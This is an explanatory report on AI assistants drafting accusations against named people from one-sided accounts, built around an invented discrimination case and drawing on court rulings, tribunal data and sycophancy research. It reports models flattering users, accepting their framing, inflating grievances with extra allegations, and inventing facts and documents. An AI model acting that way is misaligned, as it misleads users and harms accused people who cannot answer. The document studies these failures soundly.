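# AI help with writing accusations against named people when only the accuser has been heard

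## What the user asks for and what the assistant cannot know

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to write complaints about other people, which they send to employers or government agencies or post publicly on social media. These complaints often accuse a named person of discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of race, sex, age or another legally protected characteristic. The assistant hears only from the complainant, the user making the accusation, and the accused person usually does not know about the conversation.

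In an invented case, Dana is a Black analyst who has worked at a firm for six years. She applied to be team lead, and the manager, Robert Cole, chose a white colleague who had been there for two years. Dana tells the assistant that Cole said in her interview that the firm needs "someone who fits the client's image". A coworker has since told her that Cole "never promotes people like us". She asks for a LinkedIn post exposing Cole as a racist who blocks Black staff.

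Dana may well be right about Cole, but her request mixes several kinds of statement, and she is in a much better position to vouch for some than for others.

### Sorting Dana's account

Dana's account is everything she tells the assistant about events, true or not. An observation is something she saw, heard or received herself. Hearsay is something another person told her. An inference is a conclusion she draws from her observations, such as what Cole's motive was. A characterisation is a label for a person or an act, such as "racist" or "discriminatory".

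| What Dana says or implies | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| She applied and did not get the post | Observation | Her application and the firm's reply |
| A white colleague with two years' service got it | Observation | What everyone in the office can see |
| Cole made the choice | Depends on how she knows | Perhaps his own word, perhaps a guess; a panel may have voted |
| Cole said the firm needs "someone who fits the client's image" | Observation | Her memory of the interview |
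| By "image" he meant race | Inference | The remark and the outcome |
| Cole "never promotes people like us" | Hearsay | The coworker's word |
| Cole turned her down because she is Black | Inference | All of the above |
| Cole blocks Black staff | Inference | Her own case and the coworker's comment |
| Cole is a racist | Characterisation | The inferences |

Dana did hear the coworker's comment, so "a coworker told me that Cole never promotes people like us" could be accurate word for word even if Cole has promoted five Black analysts. "Never" covers Cole's whole history of promotions, which the coworker may not have seen, and "people like us" could mean analysts or Black staff.

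Dana wants a post whose headline is based on the last two rows of the table. Her strongest evidence, the remark in the interview, is further up, and she can report it first-hand.

Dana also has not mentioned the interview scores, the criteria for the job, or Cole's own explanation. She has not said who else applied, whom Cole promoted in earlier rounds, or what he was talking about just before he mentioned the client. The colleague has been at the firm for two years but may have worked somewhere else for ten years before that. Dana could fill some of these gaps if the assistant asked her, but most of the papers are in the firm's files.

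### Why one account rarely settles it

A bank statement shows whether a firm failed to pay a month's wages, but a rejected application doesn't show whether the decision was lawful, because that can depend on why the manager made it. Dana's claim depends on Cole's motive, or on a comparison between her and other candidates, and she is poorly placed to judge either.

The UK Supreme Court said in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021) that the employer naturally holds the information about why it made a decision, while the claimant can only draw inferences from outward conduct. Efobi, a postman born in Nigeria who had computing qualifications, applied for more than 30 management and IT jobs at Royal Mail and got none of them. An employment tribunal dismissed his claim of direct discrimination, and the Supreme Court let that decision stand. The judges repeated an earlier court's view that differences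 in status and treatment, on their own, "only indicate a possibility of discrimination". Dana has somewhat more than that, because she has the remark and knows the race of the person who got the job, which Efobi's tribunal had no evidence about.

Cole may not know his own motive either. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) draw on psychological research to argue that people who discriminate are often unaware of it. In one set of experiments they cite, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were around, but insisted, however they were asked, that the others had made no difference. If hiring works the same way, Cole could sincerely deny the charge and still be wrong. English judges have long assumed something similar. In *IGEN Ltd & Ors v Wong* (2005), the Court of Appeal quoted older guidance that few employers admit discrimination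 "even to themselves", and that some of it rests on an assumption that the candidate "would not have fitted in". Cole's remark about fitting the client's image is close to that phrase.

In the US Supreme Court case *Ash v. Tyson Foods, Inc.* (2006), a plant manager had on occasion called two Black superintendents "boy" and then promoted two white men instead of them. A lower court had held that the word was no evidence of bias without "black" or "white" in front of it. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back, because a speaker's meaning may depend on context, tone of voice, local custom and the history of a word. An assistant reading the remark Dana quotes can't hear the tone and has only the context Dana supplies.

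The closest match to Dana's story is in *Section 15 Race and Color Discrimination* (2006), a chapter of the manual of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work. It describes Charles, a fictional Black applicant who loses a shop job to a less experienced white applicant. The hiring manager tells the investigator that the shop wanted "a clean cut image". The investigator treats this as a reason to look harder. She speaks to Charles's last employer, who praises him, and interviews the person hired, whose "image" seems no better than Charles's. She also notices that the entire staff is white although the local pool of qualified workers is much more diverse. She waits until she has this evidence to conclude that the shop discriminated.

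Nobody has done that work for Dana. If Cole meant that clients want a white team lead, that is no defence for the firm, because under the EEOC guidance customer preference does not excuse discrimination. If he was talking about suits and ties, the remark is much weaker evidence of discrimination, though under the same guidance investigators should watch for "code words" that sound neutral but carry a racial meaning in context.

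Comparison is no easier for Dana. Researchers can measure discrimination by sending employers matched fictitious applications that differ only in the name at the top. In one such experiment, in Boston and Chicago, résumés with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks, but as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, such a statistic cannot establish what happened in an individual decision. Kline and Walters (2019), in *Audits as Evidence*, get closer to the single employer by using several applications for each job. They estimate that in at least 85% of jobs where the employer contacted both of two white applicants and neither of two Black ones, the employer was discriminating illegally. That strong evidence required four comparable applications to the same job, whereas Dana has one decision and two candidates with different careers. Even the firm's full records might not help much. Kleinberg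 and colleagues note that with, say, ten hires in five years and twenty qualifications that could plausibly matter, nobody can find a true match for the rejected candidate.

Dana's message therefore fits at least four different states of the world.

- Her accusation may be true and provable. Cole passed her over because of her race, and the interview scores put her first.
- It may be true but unprovable. He did exactly the same thing, kept no notes, and made the remark with nobody else in the room.
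- Dana may be sincerely mistaken. She heard the remark correctly, but the colleague had run a larger team at a previous firm and Cole chose on that basis.
- Dana may have invented some or all of it, perhaps out of anger at losing the post.

These cases can also mix, as when a real remark is reported with an embellished quotation from the coworker. Dana could type the same words in any of these cases, so the assistant can't tell from her words which one it is dealing with.

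### Three destinations

Where the text will go determines whether anyone will try to find out which of the four is true, and whether Cole gets to answer.

If Dana sends a grievance to her employer, the employer investigates. In Britain the standard comes from Acas, the public body that advises on disputes at work. Under its *Code of Practice 1* (2012), employers should carry out any investigation needed to establish the facts, let employees put their case before anyone makes a decision, and allow an appeal. Acas (2026) has since opened a consultation on a new draft, so the details may change. The weakness is that the firm is judging its own manager. In the Wong case the employment tribunal thought it could conclude that two senior staff had "closed ranks" behind the manager whose authority the complainant had challenged.

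When someone complains to an agency or tribunal, an outsider examines the accusation. In the United States, Dana would file a "charge" with the EEOC. According to the EEOC's *What You Can Expect After a Charge is Filed*, the agency notifies the employer within 10 days and invites a position statement, a written reply with the employer's defences. Dana can then read and respond to that statement, and the EEOC may interview witnesses and collect documents before telling both sides the result. The EEOC states that a charge is a complaint, not a finding of discrimination. The charge names the firm as the respondent, so Cole would probably answer through his employer. If the agency finds no reasonable cause, the complainant can still go to court within 90 days, according to the EEOC's *The Charge Handling Process*, which matters for anyone whose accusation is true but hard to prove.

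Nobody investigates an accusation posted on LinkedIn. Cole can reply, but many people who read the post will never see his reply, and no one is obliged to get the interview scores. Dana may still have decent reasons for going public. She may not trust the firm to examine itself, an agency can be slow, and a post might bring forward other people whom Cole turned down. But an error does the most damage on LinkedIn, since clients and future employers would read the word "racist" next to Cole's name without seeing anything in his defense.

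The law treats these settings differently. Defamation means making a false statement of fact to others that damages an identifiable person's reputation, though the exact test varies by country. A post saying that Cole blocks Black staff identifies him and makes a claim that could be false.

Privilege legally protects statements made in certain settings, even if they prove false. A complaint to an employer or an agency often has some privilege, commonly on condition that the complainant acts in good faith, while a public post usually has none.

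### What the assistant can check

An assistant can check the account for inconsistencies. If Dana dates the interview to March and her application to April, it can ask her which is right. It can read whatever she uploads, such as the job advertisement, the rejection email or her appraisals. With web access it can look for public records, such as earlier tribunal decisions against the firm, or the colleague's professional profile, which might show what the colleague did before those two years of service. None of this is conclusive. Dana chooses which documents to share, people write their own profiles, and a firm with no tribunal decisions against it may have employees who never sued.

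The assistant cannot question Cole or the coworker, and it cannot open the firm's personnel files. It also cannot reliably tell from the wording whether Dana is lying. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 computer models that tried to separate honest from deceptive text. Average accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, and large language models did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods. Much of this research used fake reviews, which are very different from accounts of a workplace dispute, and accuracy dropped when researchers tried a model on a new dataset.

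A tool that is 74.4% accurate at detecting invented accounts can still flag more honest accounts than invented ones. Suppose that one account in ten is invented (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic) and that the tool is right 74.4% of the time on honest and invented accounts alike. Out of 100 accounts, it would flag about 7 of the 10 invented ones and about 23 of the 90 honest ones, so roughly three out of four flagged complainants would be honest.

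Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, got worse results still. They asked people to argue for a statement, recorded whether the writers believed it, and counted a text as deceptive only when it went against its writer's belief. The models performed close to chance on these texts. With a simple prompt, language models mostly labelled the texts truthful, and larger models such as GPT-4o still tended to do so when the researchers varied the prompt. The paper also cites research showing that honest people speaking in a second language can give simpler, less detailed accounts that resemble deceptive speech. If the same holds for typed accounts, an assistant that treated a lack of detail as a warning sign would be more likely to doubt honest users who write in a second language.

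Both papers cover older models; the literature search by Loconte and colleagues ended in March 2025. Current models are far more capable and may do better. But if honest and dishonest writers don't differ in any consistent way in their writing, as Velutharambath and colleagues found, a more capable model has little more to detect. Even a perfect lie detector would catch only an invented accusation. Dana would pass if she were right and could prove it, right but unable to prove it, or honestly mistaken.

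Asking Dana questions is more useful here than treating her with suspicion. The assistant can ask who else was in the interview, what Cole said just before the remark, and which promotions the coworker had in mind. It cannot verify her answers, but they would move some statements to a different row of the table and might change what she wants to publish. A model prone to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user beyond what the evidence supports, may skip the questions and start writing the post.

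## Workplace grievances written with AI

Dana might drop the LinkedIn post and ask the assistant to write a grievance to her employer instead. British employers now receive enough grievances written with AI that law firms publish advice on handling them, and Australia's workplace tribunal has changed its rules because of claims written this way.

### What employers report

The British law firm Irwin Mitchell polled 200 HR professionals for *Lawyers Say AI-driven Complaints Raise Unrealistic Hopes, Deepening Workplace Divides* (2025). Sixty percent suspected that an employee had used AI in at least one grievance. Just over half (52%) found AI-drafted grievances harder to resolve, and blamed formal or legalistic language and a lack of personal context. One in three had dealt with a tribunal claim or other litigation that they believed the employee had prepared with AI.

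The poll measures how many businesses suspected that a grievance was written with AI. Nobody checked who had written what, so the poll can't support the opening claim in Irwin Mitchell's press release that 60% of UK businesses have "handled" AI-generated grievances. "At least one" could also mean one grievance out of two hundred. It is unclear whether the 52% is a share of everyone polled or only of those who thought they had seen such a grievance. Irwin Mitchell also earns money by advising on these disputes, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.

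HR managers also tend to notice AI when the writing is bloated. If an employee asks an assistant to tidy up a one-page complaint, the reader may never suspect AI was used, and then the complaint won't affect anyone's view of AI-written grievances. Employers and their lawyers are therefore probably describing the worse cases.

### How a short account grows

According to Pinsent Masons' *AI-driven grievances require 'human centred' response from UK firms*, HR departments used to receive short, factual accounts and now receive long, dense, confident documents with a legal or half-legal framing. Elaine Huttley, who heads employment law at Irwin Mitchell, speaks of "a 30 page grievance". The law firm Lewis Silkin says AI-written grievances often contain exaggerated language and broader accusations than people make when they write for themselves. None of these firms gives a count of pages or allegations,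 and all are describing their own practice. But their descriptions agree, and Dana's account could grow in the same way.

Suppose that Dana works in Britain. She types in Cole's remark, the outcome and the coworker's comment, and asks for "a formal grievance for discrimination". A draft could then grow like this:

1. The assistant lays out headings, such as background, legal basis, impact and remedy. Dana has supplied material for the background only, so the assistant has to find something to put under the others.
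2. Under "legal basis" it cites the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main discrimination law. Direct discrimination fits what Dana says. The Act also prohibits harassment and victimisation, and a draft that aims to look thorough lists those too. Victimisation means punishing someone over an earlier discrimination complaint, and Dana has never made one.
3. Dana complained only about race. But "image" could hint at age or sex as well, so the draft adds both "in the alternative". Cole now faces three accusations on the strength of one word.
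4. The remark and the coworker's comment become "a sustained pattern of exclusion". The missing interview scores become a failure of transparency by the firm, and Dana's disappointment becomes damage to her health.
5. The draft repeats the main accusation under each heading and loses an "I think" or "it seemed to me" on the way, so that by the last page Cole's motive reads like an established fact.
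6. It ends with demands for disciplinary action and compensation. When HR replies, Dana pastes in the reply and gets back a rebuttal with new points in it.

A solicitor might also plead harassment, but would normally first ask Dana whether anything had happened to support it. If nobody asks, Dana can end up signing accusations she never had in mind. Lewis Silkin describes strong claims that reflect "the tool's suggestions more than the employee's actual intent". Ailie Murray, a partner at the law firm Travers Smith, writes in the business magazine Raconteur that a claimant in an employment tribunal used AI to write a letter accusing the employer of corporate manslaughter, although nobody had died.

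### What the extra pages do

An investigator can't skip the padding. The duty to run a fair procedure is the same whether or not AI wrote the grievance, and a British tribunal can adjust an award by up to 25% if an employer unreasonably fails to follow the Acas code. Murray thinks employers have to review even the hopeless points carefully, which takes time and adds to legal fees. Lewis Silkin suggests that HR meet the employee early, ask for the main complaints in the employee's own words, agree a short summary, and avoid answering point by point, since that invites another long rebuttal. Laura Kennedy of Pinsent Masons also warns HR against feeding the document into its own AI, because the two sides would then be swapping machine-written letters. The advice seems sensible, but it means HR has to use a meeting to recover roughly what the employee originally typed into the assistant.

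The law firms write for employers and pay much less attention to the colleague whom the grievance names. Cole would have to answer the age and sex allegations along with the one Dana cares about. He can respond to a quoted remark from a particular interview, but "a sustained pattern" with no dates gives him nothing to check. He is also less likely to talk to Dana after reading an accusation that he victimised her, and Pinsent Masons thinks that AI drafts can shut down these informal conversations. His privacy is also at risk if Dana typed his name and a serious allegation into a commercial chatbot. Under the rules that now apply in Australian tribunal cases, people should not give public AI tools personal information about anyone else involved, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026).

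If Dana is telling the truth, she may be in the worst position of anyone. Her best evidence is Cole's remark, which may not appear until page nine. At the meeting she will have to defend allegations she didn't think of, and if she can't, the investigator may start to doubt the remark too. She may also overestimate what she can win. Huttley finds that AI tools often exaggerate how badly an employer has breached someone's rights and how much a tribunal might award, which makes a settlement harder to reach.

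Internal grievances rarely become public, but an Australian tribunal ruled on a similar case. An employer dismissed a software developer in Sydney who had become "ungovernable", partly because he relied on AI for messages at work. Sadler reports that the tribunal rejected his unfair dismissal claim and called the messages "dense, repetitive and often rambling", and frequently "demanding and overbearing".

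### Rising claims in Australia

That tribunal was the Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes across Australia and has published more about AI-written claims than most such bodies. The relevant claims are for unfair dismissal and under "general protections", where a worker alleges that the employer acted for a prohibited reason, such as the worker's race or an earlier complaint.

The Commission received a little over 30,000 applications a year until around 2023, then 40,190 in 2023–24 and 44,075 in 2024–25, according to Dynamic Business. By the end of April 2026, with two months of the year to go, it had almost matched that record, according to the Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026). At that pace, it would receive about 53,000 applications over the full year. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals perfect storm as AI, funding cuts hit*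 (2026) reports that unfair dismissal claims rose by 41%, general protections claims over dismissals by 62%, and other general protections disputes by 135%.

Justice Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, blames AI for most of this. In his *President's statement* (2026), he argues that dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market, that this link broke at about the time AI tools became popular, and that AI-generated language now appears widely in applications. He presents this as a reasonable inference and doesn't claim to have measured it. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent?* considers a rival explanation, that the government had given the Commission more kinds of case to hear, and cites Hatcher's reply that the growth came from the traditional types of claim.

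The Commission also paid the consultancy Pivot to survey 408 applicants and 211 respondents and carry out 18 interviews, according to HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases*. About 40% of the applicants had used AI to prepare or manage their case. The Commission's members, who decide the cases, saw signs of AI use by one or both sides in 50 to 75% of their cases. Some of the gap could come from applicants who didn't admit using AI, and some from employers who used it.

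According to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), Pivot's report suggests that AI leads to more claims in three ways. It removes effort that used to put people off. It makes them more confident, sometimes by flattering them. And it directs people who aren't eligible to claim unfair dismissal, for instance because they hadn't been in the job long enough, towards general protections claims.

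The redirection matters most to the manager who is named. A worker can win an unfair dismissal case without proving anything about a manager's motive, but a general protections claim depends on the reason for the decision. A worker who starts with "they sacked me after two months and never told me why" might end up with a document alleging that a particular manager dismissed her because of her race. She may believe it by then, and it may be true, but she would have made the accusation because an eligibility rule led her to a different kind of claim.

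Since 20 October 2026 the Commission has required people to disclose how they used AI and to check every fact, quotation and legal reference themselves. A second AI tool does not count as a check. Witness statements must be based on the witness's own knowledge and use the witness's own words. If a document breaks these rules, the Commission can give it less weight, order costs or dismiss the case. Under the same guidance, disclosing AI use does not count against anyone.

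Lawyers quoted in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) saw a tension between one paragraph of the rules, which allows people to prepare a witness statement with AI, and another, which rules out using it "to create the factual content". The two are consistent if AI may help with how a witness describes events but may not add facts. Dana's draft broke that rule by step 4 at the latest.

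### What people gain from the help

Hatcher also sees a benefit. In a February 2026 speech quoted in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*, he said a dismissed employee can use AI to learn within minutes that the Commission exists, what it looks for in a claim, and that there are 21 days to apply. He called this "a win in terms of access to justice". AI can also help someone argue a case. Gregory Baker, a computing academic, represented himself against Macquarie University in 2026 with the help of AI agents he had trained, and the Commission ruled that the university should treat him as an ongoing part-time employee. Monash Lens' *An 'AI legal team' has won its first case* calls this a rare win, and most people have far less technical skill than Baker.

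The best data on ordinary people come from complaints about banks and other financial firms. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) examined 1,134,512 complaints that consumers sent to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between March 2015 and March 2024. It counted a complaint as probably AI-written only if a detection program scored it at 99% or more. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8% in March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, firms gave relief, such as a refund or a correction, in 49.3% of the probably AI-written cases and 39.9% of the probably human ones.

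That gap alone doesn't show that AI helped, because people who use it may differ from people who don't. So the researchers looked at how many homes in each complainant's zip code had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predict AI use, and the researchers assumed that neither affects a firm's decision in any other way. Neither predicted relief in complaints from before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. On this basis, AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.9 to 8.9.

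Shin and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism without changing the facts. Participants played the part of a complaint handler and rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money. Edited complaints scored about 0.3 points higher, both with 301 members of the public and with 303 graduates who had worked in finance. In a third experiment, with 406 participants and 50 other complaints, the edited versions were no longer than the originals but still scored 0.17 points higher, so clearer writing helps even without extra length. Added length might explain part of the larger gain in the first two experiments, but this is a guess because the complaints were different too.

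Early use was highest in areas where more people speak another language at home. On average, people who used AI would also have been less likely than others to get relief without it. The paper interprets this as AI being an "equalizer" for people who struggle to make their case, though the data might look much the same if these people had weaker cases.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured AI use in 687,241 consumer complaints with a different method, which estimates the AI-assisted share of a whole body of text without labelling individual complaints. By late 2024, about 18% of the text appeared to be AI-assisted. The figure was 18.2% in urban areas and 10.9% elsewhere, and it was slightly higher in areas with less formal education (19.9%) than in those with more (17.4%). Across states, it ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas. The education figures fit the idea that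 AI helps people who find formal writing hard, but the urban figures don't particularly support it.

All of these complaints were against companies. A bank can look up the transaction, and if it refunds someone by mistake, it loses some money. An employer that wrongly upholds a grievance against Cole may end his career there. Firms may grant relief just to close a case, so a complaint can succeed without being true. If readers favour clear writing when the facts are identical, they will presumably favour a well-written false complaint over a badly written false one. Cole can use an AI assistant for his reply, and HRD reports that employers increasingly use them for theirs.

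The case for help is strong, though, when a truthful employee writes poor English. The experiments changed no facts, so the gain did not depend on adding statutes or allegations. Dana could benefit from one clear page without the other fourteen pages.

### Are more of the complaints false?

No evidence so far shows that AI increases the share of complaints that are false.

AI may not account for the whole rise in claims. Someone who would have complained anyway and used ChatGPT for the form submits a longer document but does not add to the number of claims. Claims to the Fair Work Commission rose by roughly 30% in 2023–24, when Shin and colleagues could detect AI in fewer than one in ten American consumer complaints. Their strict threshold may have missed some AI use, and Australian workers may have adopted AI sooner, but AI would have had to bring in a great many new claimants very early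 to explain the whole increase.

Even if AI caused every additional complaint, some of them could be well founded, because people with good cases also give up when complaining is hard. In an invented example, 100 employees complain without AI, and 60 of their complaints are well founded. With AI, another 40 employees complain, and half of their complaints are well founded. The well-founded share falls from 60% to 57%, and HR has 20 more unfounded complaints to deal with, but 20 wronged people who would have kept quiet have spoken up. With other numbers, the share could rise.

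Tribunals also call claims weak for many reasons other than untruth. In *Deysel v Electra Lift Co.* (2025), the applicant needed an extension of time and admitted that he had prepared his claim with ChatGPT. Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence folly called out by Fair Work Commission* reports that the Commission found the application deficient. A late or badly argued claim can still describe real mistreatment. Hall & Wilcox's *Self-represented litigant makes an AI-generated claim* (2026) reports that a former Aldi worker who relied on AI had to pay $1,230 towards the company's legal costs because his claim had no reasonable prospect of success, which is a legal judgment about his chances rather than a finding that he lied.

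Pivot's research comes closest to supporting the worry. It distinguishes applicants who check what the AI writes, and even ask it to argue against them, from those who accept fluent answers at face value. Those who accepted the answers uncritically were more likely to bring weaker claims, and some cited invented cases. A proper test would compare outcomes for similar complaints written with and without AI. Even that would be imperfect, because the rate at which tribunals uphold discrimination claims doesn't reliably show how many are true.

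There is much better evidence that AI puts false statements into complaints, whether or not the underlying complaint is true. In 2025, Hatcher asked ChatGPT for an unfair dismissal application and a witness statement. In less than 10 minutes, it produced what he called a "substantially-invented story" and suggested he could expect $15,000 to $40,000. Newer models may do this less often, but around 60% of the AI users in Pivot's survey relied on the free version of their tool.

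A delivery driver named Ba claimed in an Australian court that two companies had misclassified him as a contractor, underpaid him and dismissed him unlawfully. According to Piper Alderman's *Judge issues cautionary tale about the dangers of befriending artificial intelligence*, he relied on a list of 38 documents, each supposed to prove a "Key Point", and cited their reference numbers throughout his claim. AI had generated the list, and the court inferred that the documents did not exist. Dundas Lawyers reports that the court dismissed the claim for that reason, so Ba may still have been right about his pay.

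## Experiments on how models treat a one-sided account

Pivot's research for the Fair Work Commission listed flattery among the ways AI makes people more confident about bringing a claim. Other researchers have measured this flattery more directly by giving a model one person's description of a conflict and checking how often the model sides with that person.

### Sycophancy in a dispute

Early tests of sycophancy used questions with known answers. If a user writes that Nice is the capital of France and the model agrees, anyone can see the mistake. Disputes between people seldom have known answers. If Dana asks whether she is right to be furious with Cole and the model says she is, a reader can't tell from that one conversation whether the reply is a fair judgment or flattery.

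Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for this problem, use the term "social sycophancy" for replies that protect the user's self-image more than the situation warrants. They measure four forms of it:

- Validation means affirming the user's feelings and point of view.
- Indirectness means hedging where the user needs clear advice.
- Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation without questioning it.
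- Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

Framing matters most for someone writing an accusation. Dana has inferred that Cole turned her down because she is Black, and she takes this for granted in her request. A model that accepts this goes straight to wording the post. ELEPHANT tested 11 models on 3,777 statements from an advice forum that rest on an assumption, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". The models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time. A single sentence gives a model almost no information, so asking what had happened would usually have been a better reply.

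Training may be part of the cause. Developers train models partly on people's choices between two replies. Cheng and colleagues examined collections of these choices and found that the preferred replies were slightly more validating and less direct. In one set, 38% of preferred replies validated the user, compared with 33% of rejected ones. The researchers found no such difference in how often replies accepted the user's assumptions, so people's preferences may not explain why models do this.

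Training a model to sound kind can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) tested five models retrained to write more warmly on trivia, medical and similar questions. When users added a mistaken belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap widened when the user sounded sad, but anger made no significant difference. The study used older models and questions with right answers, so its results may not carry over to accusations, but the finding on sadness may be relevant because many people who have just lost a promotion will sound sad.

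### How often models take the user's side

The best-known comparison between models and people is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which *Science* published in March 2026. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had one fewer experiment.

The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, on three kinds of message. The first was 3,027 requests for advice that people had already answered. The human answers endorsed what the asker had done or planned in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more often. Judging by the paper's chart, this probably means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%. The second was 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was in the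 wrong. Readers had blamed the poster in all of these posts, but the models on average sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The rates for advice requests and harmful acts leave out replies that took no clear position. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies counted. A model that mostly gave neutral suggestions could therefore get a high score from the few replies in which it took a side.

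In these tests, the model also judges whether the user behaved well, whereas Dana wants it to condemn somebody else. In a quarrel between flatmates, the two judgments are nearly the same. But nobody is accusing Dana of anything, so a model could be too quick to approve of users' conduct and still be careful about blaming Cole.

### What agreement does to the user

In the *Science* study, Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, where readers had judged the narrator to be in the wrong each time. Some read an AI reply that took the narrator's side, and others read one that agreed with the Reddit readers. The supportive reply made people feel 62% more in the right in one experiment and 43% more in the other. It also made them 28% and 21% less willing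 to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The researchers set up one model to be sycophantic about as often as commercial products are, and another not to be sycophantic. People who talked to the sycophantic model felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair things than those who talked to the other. Everyone talked to one of the two models, so some of the gap could come from the non-sycophantic model making people doubt themselves.

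The results didn't change when the replies were friendly rather than machine-like, or when participants were told that a human had written them. Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use that model again, which gives developers a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy.

In the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues looked for a reason in the replies. The sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's perspective. The analysis was exploratory and compared models that the researchers had deliberately made different, but the result fits what can go wrong with a complaint. If the assistant never brings up how Cole might see things, nothing prompts Dana to think about the interview scores or the colleague's earlier career.

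People are sometimes right to be less willing to make peace. In the imagined conflicts, Reddit readers had already judged the narrator to be wrong, so an apology made sense. But if Cole did pass Dana over because of her race, Dana has nothing to apologise for, and a model that nudged her towards repairing the relationship would harm her. The finding about certainty applies better to her case. A single conversation made people surer of their position without giving them any new facts about the other person, and the same could happen to Dana before a grievance meeting. The drop in willingness to repair a conflict gives some experimental support to Pinsent Masons' worry about informal conversations.

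### The same conflict from each side

When a model backs a user whom Reddit readers blamed, it may have different values from those readers. ELEPHANT accounts for this with a test based on 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the narrator. GPT-4o retold each story from the other person's point of view. A model then judged each version separately and could answer only "at fault" or "not at fault". A model with consistent values should not clear both people, whatever those values are.

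On average, the 11 models cleared both parties of wrongdoing in 48% of conflicts. The rate was 15% each for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 40% for GPT-4o. It was above 55% for most of the open models and reached 68% for Llama-3-8B.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with 1,000 pairs of stories and newer models. They also compared two ways of reaching the same model. Researchers run most such tests through the API, the connection that software developers use, while somebody like Dana would use the ordinary website.

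| Model | Cleared both sides through the API | Cleared both sides on the consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82% | 43% |

For three of the four models, the website cleared both people about twice as often as the API did. Companies add instructions to their consumer products, often to make them warmer, but Klem and Peters could not establish whether these instructions caused the gap. DeepSeek's website cleared both people less often than its API, so researchers can't simply adjust API results upwards.

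They also measured how often ChatGPT-5.3 accepted the poster's framing, using 1,000 posts whose writers Reddit readers had blamed. It did so in about 93% of replies on the website and 63% through the API. These rates are probably too high, because GPT-4o did the scoring and counted accepted framing more often than people did. In a sample of 100 replies, it marked 53 as accepting the framing, while two human readers marked 31 and 36. The difference between the website and the API is more reliable, since GPT-4o scored both.

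Clearing both people can be partly reasonable, even if it looks contradictory, because each narrator chooses what to include. If Dana describes the remark about the client's image and Cole describes a colleague with ten years' experience elsewhere, a careful reader could sympathise with both. The best reply to either would be conditional, such as "if that is the whole story, you have a point", but the test allows only a verdict. Nobody on Reddit voted on the retold versions, so the researchers assume that people would reject them.

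Even so, the result should make Dana cautious about treating a model's agreement as support for her case. When a model would tell each person that they did nothing wrong, its verdict depends only on who is typing. Cole could tell the same app that an analyst is calling him a racist because he promoted someone more qualified, and get the same reassurance.

Models that reason at length before they answer may do better. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, extended the ELEPHANT test to only one such model, DeepSeek R1, and found less moral sycophancy.

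### Swapping "mine" and "theirs"

In ELEPHANT, the two versions of a conflict differ in more than the narrator, because GPT-4o may have left out a detail or made an excuse sound better when it retold the story. Christian and Mazor (2026) removed that problem in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They wrote 60 disputes, always showed the model both positions, and between runs swapped only the labels marking which position was the user's ("mine") and which was the opponent's ("theirs").

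The model therefore gets the same arguments and facts each time, so if its answer changes after the swap, the label must be the reason. The two models tested, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, mostly leaned towards whichever position was labelled as the user's.

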